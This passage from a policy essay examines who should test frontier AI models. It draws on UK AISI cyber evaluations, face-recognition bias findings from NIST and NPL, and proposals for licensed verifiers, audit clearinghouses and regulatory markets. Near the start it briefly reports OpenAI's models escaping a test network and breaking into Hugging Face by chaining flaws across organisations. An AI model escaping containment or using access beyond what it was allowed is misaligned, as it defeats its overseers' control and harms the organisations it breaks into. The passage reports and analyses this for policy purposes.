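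Later results have made the dismissive reading harder to defend. In May, Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version had completed both of the institute's simulated attacks. UK AISI had already cut its estimated doubling time for the length of cyber tasks from eight months to 4.7. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, it was unclear whether the even faster progress of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was a new trend or a single jump. Epoch AI noted that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, improved only modestly on cyber benchmarks.

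An attack outside the laboratory has now added to the evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test network through a previously unknown flaw in internal software and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the models combined weaknesses in several organisations and found another route when one failed. These were not Anthropic's models, and a single break-in doesn't give a success rate. But the attack succeeded against a working company, whose network nobody had built to be beaten.

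UK AISI announced in April that it would build simulated networks with monitoring and live responses to attacks. Tests on those networks would provide direct evidence about the sceptics' objection.

### Face recognition: which algorithm, at which setting?

A similar argument about face recognition had begun years earlier. In December 2019 NIST published a study that tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. It measured false positives, in which the software wrongly matches photographs of two different people. When checking one photograph against another, many algorithms made this mistake 10 to 100 times more often with Asian and African American faces than with white ones. But the algorithms varied widely, and some of the most accurate ones for searching a database showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups.

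The Washington Post reported that the study confirmed racial bias in many systems. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, argued that the study showed the best algorithms were neither racist nor sexist. Each organisation had evidence for what it said about the algorithms it chose to discuss. But people could not tell from either conclusion whether their city's police used one of the good algorithms or one of the bad ones.

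Britain's measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), answered that question for one system. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tests the software that police use to search the Police National Database for a suspect's face. NPL used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images with equal numbers from each group. With no minimum score for a match, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

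Police can set a threshold, a similarity score below which the software doesn't return a photograph. A higher threshold gives fewer false matches but misses more of the people police are looking for. The next table gives the rate of correct matches for everyone, and the share of searches that returned a false match when the person wasn't in the database.

| Threshold | Correct match, everyone | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
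|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

Both "nearly perfect" and "badly biased" are accurate descriptions of this software, depending on the row. The ratio of false matches between groups can also mislead. At 0.80, Black women had almost 100 times as many false matches as white women, a figure that the press repeated. But the rate for white women was so low that its margin of error was as large as the rate, so the true ratio could be far from 100. At 0.70, the ratio was about five, but the gap was much larger, at 57 percentage points.

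NPL acknowledged that its photographs were mostly of good quality and that it did not test whether the officers who review the results would catch the mistakes. It also found that the mix of people police search for can affect who appears in the results more than the software's bias does, but the bias remained large after NPL adjusted for this. At a threshold of 0.70, if police searched for people in proportion to arrests, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the top false matches, though they were about 1 per cent of those arrested.

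The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, with more than 19 million photographs. More photographs mean more chances of a false match, so NPL's percentages don't apply directly to police work.

The Home Office, which commissioned the test, said that the algorithm was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". That description would be fair if police used a threshold of 0.90. But NPL had said it would choose thresholds within the range police use, and it analysed false matches at 0.80. The Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council refused to say which threshold was in force, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Without knowing the threshold, the public can't check the Home Office's description.

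Wilding and Boffey also found that police chiefs had learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the Home Office published the results. The council raised the threshold but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, which council documents described as a loss of "operational effectiveness".

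But a possible match may be wrong. In NPL's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lowered the rate of correct matches by only seven percentage points. Either many of the lost leads were false, or correct matches score lower in practice because police photographs are much worse than NPL's. The council would need to know how many of the lost leads were correct to show that the higher threshold made policing less effective. According to its documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned because of a false match.

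The findings came out in December 2025 with an announcement of plans to use face recognition more widely. Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* describes them as "tucked into" the announcement. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, policing minister Sarah Jones called the technology the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had learned of the bias only the week before. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

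Some of the coverage contained factual errors. The Morning Star described the database search as live cameras scanning people in the street, which is a different system. Biometric Update listed older people among those with higher error rates, but people over 41 had the fewest false matches. It also reported a response from Cognitec, the software's maker, that newer versions had much less bias. The police were using version 5.5, although version 5.9 was already available. As with the NIST study, evidence that a better algorithm exists does not help people whom police identify with an older one.

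The Home Office has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia, and expected to start using it in 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) covers NPL's test of the new algorithm, which the department says has "no statistically significant bias". That result is encouraging but doesn't prove that the algorithm treats groups equally. In the test of the old software at a threshold of 0.85, Black women had a false match rate of 1.2 per cent and white women had no false matches, yet NPL judged the differences at that setting too small to be statistically significant.

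### Where the disagreements came from

Poor presentation did the most damage in the DeepSeek case. CAISI had already tested gpt-oss, and could have prevented much of the argument by giving that model's hijacking rate beside the factor of 12 in its announcement. UK AISI presented its Mythos results well, but the argument over them came mainly from the design of the test, which left out defenders, so better wording could not have settled it. In the police case, NPL's report explained clearly how much the threshold mattered, but the Home Office withheld the threshold that readers needed to interpret the report.

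People's interests help explain which findings they chose to repeat. LaHood had a bill to pass, Hartford distributes open models, and the Home Office was about to expand its use of face recognition. These interests are a reason to check their claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. Hartford was right that CAISI had found no backdoor, and LaHood could cite a real weakness in DeepSeek's agents.

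## Whether the state should be the evaluator

A government that wants models tested doesn't have to run the tests. It could leave them to developers, make developers hire outside auditors, or license private firms to do the work. The argument for a state evaluator has to show why these alternatives fall short and why a government would do better. It has four premises:

1. Developers should not be the only judges of their own models.
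2. Auditors whom developers choose and pay share the developers' conflict of interest.
3. Some tests need secret knowledge or public authority.
4. A government can build an evaluator that is competent and independent enough.

### Objections and replies

Developers know their models best, can test them throughout training, and lose customers if a product does harm. A commentary in Fortune (2026) accepts that most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies, though it argues that this should change. These are good reasons for developers to test their models, but not for everyone else to rely on the results. Customers leave over harm that they suffer themselves, but if a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the hospital may never have been the developer's customer.

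The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticises current American proposals mainly for letting AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. Defenders of this arrangement can point to financial auditing, where companies also choose and pay their auditors. Most of those audits are useful, partly because an auditor that approves false accounts can lose its reputation and its licence.

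This deterrent would probably be weaker in AI, because an auditor would have fewer clients to lose. Suppose an auditor has *n* equally valuable clients and loses one whenever it writes a harsh report. If it writes a lenient report instead, there is a probability *c* that the licensing body finds out and takes away its licence, which loses it all *n* clients. Leniency is then more profitable whenever *c* is below 1/*n*. An accounting firm with 100 clients therefore has a financial reason to be honest if its chance of being caught is above 1 per cent. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an AI auditor might have two clients, and its chance of being caught would have to be above 50 per cent. If a harsh report lost the client only half the time, that threshold would fall to 25 per cent.

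Some tests require secret knowledge, and the Federation of American Scientists gives the example of testing whether a model could help design a nuclear weapon. But private contractors can hold security clearances, and companies already manage American nuclear weapons laboratories. Governments can also give private auditors legal authority to inspect developers' records. They can't easily hand over the decision about who may see the secrets, or the power to order a model off the market. The need for secrecy and authority therefore supports government control of a few tests, mainly those concerning weapons and cyber attacks, while private firms could do much of the rest.

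The last premise is the most disputed. Hadfield and Clark, who propose private regulators in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), agree that independent bodies should test frontier models. But they doubt that governments can recruit the engineers or give them enough reason to invent better tests: "This is just not what the public sector is good at." The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), is more worried about independence. It expects two Supreme Court decisions to weaken neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to agencies on unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission.

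UK AISI's rapid growth and its record of finding flaws are the best evidence that a state evaluator can be competent. It is harder to show that one can be independent, given how American officials treated CAISI in 2026.

Most people on both sides of this debate want someone other than the developer to check the most dangerous models, but they disagree about whether a government can do it well. Choosing a private assessor doesn't settle that question, because a government that can't judge a model will also struggle to judge the firm that tested it.

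### Licensed verification organisations

The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 relied on private firms called independent verification organisations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would license these firms, and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one. The developer would normally choose and pay its verifier, which would check whether the developer followed its own published safety framework and whether that framework kept catastrophic risk acceptably low.

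After a bad finding, the verifier could refer violations to federal or state attorneys general, who could seek fines of up to $1 million a day. But the Canary Institute's essay *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* points out that the developer could still release the model. A year of maximum fines would be about 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $30 billion. The essay also found nothing in the draft that tied the model a developer assessed to the one it released, and suggests registering a digital fingerprint of the assessed weights.

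Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a revised version of their bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into Hugging Face (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license verifiers. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one.

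The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets deadlines for what follows an unfavorable report. The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the government sees it. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the verifier has another seven to say whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the verifier's opinion to the government and publish a redacted version of the report.

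If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for a renewable 90 days on a full one (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026)). For less urgent dangers, the main pressure on the developer would come from publicity.

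The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be frank. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. The June draft gave verifiers a weaker incentive, because it protected them from claims for losses caused by models they had audited.

But the bill defines a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. Deciding whether they do requires a value judgement as well as a technical one, and a private firm would be the first to make that decision.

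Supporters such as Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, value the scheme's flexibility, since the bill doesn't write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes the idea, predicts in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that competition among verifiers will produce "a race to the top". Competition would raise standards if developers wanted the most credible certificate, perhaps to show a court or an insurer, but would lower them if developers wanted the cheapest or most lenient one.

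CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI has endorsed the bill. The bill would benefit OpenAI by stopping states from imposing their own rules on frontier developers' audits and reports about catastrophic risk. But the endorsement isn't good evidence that OpenAI is using regulation to keep out smaller competitors, because the heaviest duties would fall only on the largest companies.

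In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it by 3 January 2027. Connecticut has already created a pilot scheme in which a state department may approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies in court but wouldn't fully protect them.

### A clearinghouse for audits

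The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse would break the financial link between a developer and its auditor. Developers that joined would pay fees to fund a group of accredited auditors. The clearinghouse, a federal body, would set the accreditation standards and assign auditors to developers. An auditor that wrote a harsh report would not lose a client, because the developer could not replace it. In the calculation above, the auditor would lose nothing by being honest, so even a small chance of being caught would make leniency the worse choice.

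An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this design. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new rules. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and other teams rechecked some of their readings. In 2013 the researchers reported that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely. The factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the payment system. Smoke is also easier to recheck than an AI model, because an instrument can measure it directly.

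Joining the clearinghouse is optional, a weakness the Gujarat scheme didn't have. A developer that expected bad findings could stay out, or leave and take its fees with it. Although it could no longer punish an individual auditor, it could threaten the budget that pays them all. A compulsory levy would remove that threat. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, so the court decisions that worry its proposers could expose it to political pressure too.

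### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would give private firms more power than either of these schemes would. Anthropic would be one of the regulated companies. In their design, a government decides what regulation must achieve and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer must buy regulation from one of them but may choose which one and switch later. The private regulators write rules, monitor developers and can impose fines. They compete on price and convenience but not on safety, because all of them must meet the government's standard to keep their licences.

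Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons to illustrate how a government could have licensed companies test AI models. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company. A group of experts would then license companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model would not help non-state attackers produce certain toxins. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence and raise the requirement as methods improved. Several countries could license the same company, so developers would not have to repeat similar tests in each country.

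The main objection is that capture would move to the licensing body. Developers would need to influence only the office that sets the standard and grants the licences, and the private regulators would have reasons to lobby it too. The public might be less likely to notice the capture, because every model would carry a certificate. Hadfield and Clark concede that private regulators could help their clients cheat and that the system works only if governments are willing to supervise them. They reply that supervision would be easier, because a government might oversee five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, and rival regulators would have a reason to expose each other's cheating.

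That reply is convincing for an industry with 1,000 companies, such as AI hiring software. It is much weaker for frontier models, where there might be as many regulators as developers. Hadfield and Clark themselves warn that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI.

Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether private regulators are succeeding. Suppose a government wanted less than one catastrophe per 1,000 years of a model's use. To be 95 per cent confident of that from experience alone, it would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe, which would take 150 years with 20 models in use. The government would have to judge the regulators by their methods instead, which would require experts who could test models themselves.

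### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Since the 1970s the borrowers, or the banks that package their loans, have mostly paid for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to thousands of mortgage securities, and it later downgraded 83 per cent of them, according to the official American inquiry into the financial crisis.

A change in who paid the rating agencies is better evidence of how payment affects ratings than the crisis is, because during the crisis the agencies were also using poor models of the housing market. In the early 1970s Moody's charged bond issuers while Standard & Poor's still charged investors, and Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared, as John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie reported in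 2012.

Hadfield and Clark blame weak oversight, because the rating agencies were protected from liability and had no formal government supervision. In 2006 Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission power to supervise the agencies, but by then they had already rated many of the worst securities, and the law barred the commission from regulating their methods. The FRONTIER Act would avoid this mistake by having the licensing official review verifiers' methods. After the financial crisis, the Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to rate certain securities, much as the clearinghouse would assign auditors. The final law ordered a study instead, and the commission never set up the system.

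AI testing differs from credit rating in ways that make leniency both more and less likely. Researchers can check whether a rating agency was too generous by seeing how many of the thousands of bonds it rated defaulted. A lenient AI verifier might never be checked this way, because most dangerous models may not cause a disaster. But a second team can test the same AI model within weeks, while investors may wait years to learn whether a bond was sound. A top credit rating was also worth a lot to issuers because financial rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities. An AI certificate has no comparable value yet, although legal protection for certified companies would give it some.

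### Boeing and the aviation regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing installed software that could push the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and key FAA certification engineers later told government investigators that they hadn't known about the change. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of responding employees who did checks for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

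Hadfield and Clark describe the FAA's supervision as badly underfunded, and government inspectors had repeatedly reported problems before the crashes. Without enough experts of its own, the FAA could not tell when it needed to look more closely. Any government that lets others do the testing could fail in the same way if it has too few experts.

The Boeing comparison counts more against developers' internal safety teams than against outside verifiers, because Boeing's checkers worked for Boeing. Regulators had also delegated such checks for decades while flying became very safe, so delegation can work when the regulator knows enough to supervise it.

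In other respects, AI testing starts from a weaker position than aviation testing did. The FAA could refuse to let an aircraft fly, but neither CAISI nor UK AISI can stop a release. The FAA also had detailed design standards and decades of accident investigations to draw on. An aircraft design may change little for years, while a developer can update a model within weeks of a test.

### The case for keeping government out

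The R Street Institute would leave AI governance to private bodies. It expects customers to abandon any body that gives worthless assurances. It argues that developers and users understand the different kinds of models better than officials do, and that competing private bodies can write rules to fit each kind. It also argues that these bodies are harder to capture than a single regulator. R Street warns that public regulation "tends to crowd out alternative private governance mechanisms" before they can grow.

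R Street names credit rating agencies as an example of private governance that works, which seems a poor choice after 2008. R Street's supporters can reply with an argument long made by the law professor Frank Partnoy, that financial rules requiring ratings gave the agencies business whether or not their ratings were accurate. On this view, the government caused much of the failure by protecting the agencies from the market. The same criticism applies to licensed verifiers, because a law that forces developers to hire them guarantees them customers.

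Markets punish bad assurances only when the people who rely on them can discover the fault and take their business elsewhere, which is a difficulty for R Street. Someone injured in an attack that an AI model made possible may never have used the model. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* gives a milder example, in which private bodies coordinated the technical side of the internet well but couldn't deal with misinformation and other harms outside that task.

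Insurance could bring some of those harms into the market. A proposal from the Institute for Law & AI would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own money when they judged a model safe. An insurer that was too lenient would have to pay for the resulting damage, whereas a lenient auditor could have its contract renewed. But the commentary in Fortune points out that insurers have no trusted outside assessments from which to judge catastrophic risk. An insurer also can't lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse. Insurance is therefore better suited to moderate harms than to the worst ones.

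### State, private and mixed testing

| | State evaluator | Auditor hired by the developer | Private assessor that a public body licenses or assigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to capture | Needs developers' goodwill where access is voluntary | High, since the client chooses and pays | Lower if someone else assigns and pays, but the public body becomes a target |
| Capacity | Can use secret knowledge, but pay rules and budgets limit hiring | Can pay more, but usually lacks secret knowledge | Combines private skill with public knowledge, but the public body still needs testers |
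| Political interference | Direct, through staffing and publication | Slight, unless the government is a large customer | Indirect, through licences and assignments |
| Public trust | Depends on trust in the government of the day | Weak, because the payment is an obvious conflict | Potentially stronger, but the arrangement is harder to understand |

A mixed system can limit political interference by spreading power. *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, says state attorneys general would share enforcement so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure". A president who wanted to suppress a bad report would then have to stop state officials from acting on it. A mixed system could also make it harder to tell who was responsible for a mistake, because the verifier, the licensing body and the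 developer could each blame the others.

The most promising division of work is for the state to run the few tests that need secrets and recheck a sample of the private assessors' reports. The sample it needs depends on who chooses the assessors. Suppose a recheck exposes a lenient report 80 per cent of the time. If developers choose their assessors and each assessor has two clients, the chance of exposure has to exceed 50 per cent, so the state must recheck more than 62 per cent of the reports. It would then be doing most of the testing itself. If a clearinghouse assigned and paid the assessors, a much smaller sample would be enough.
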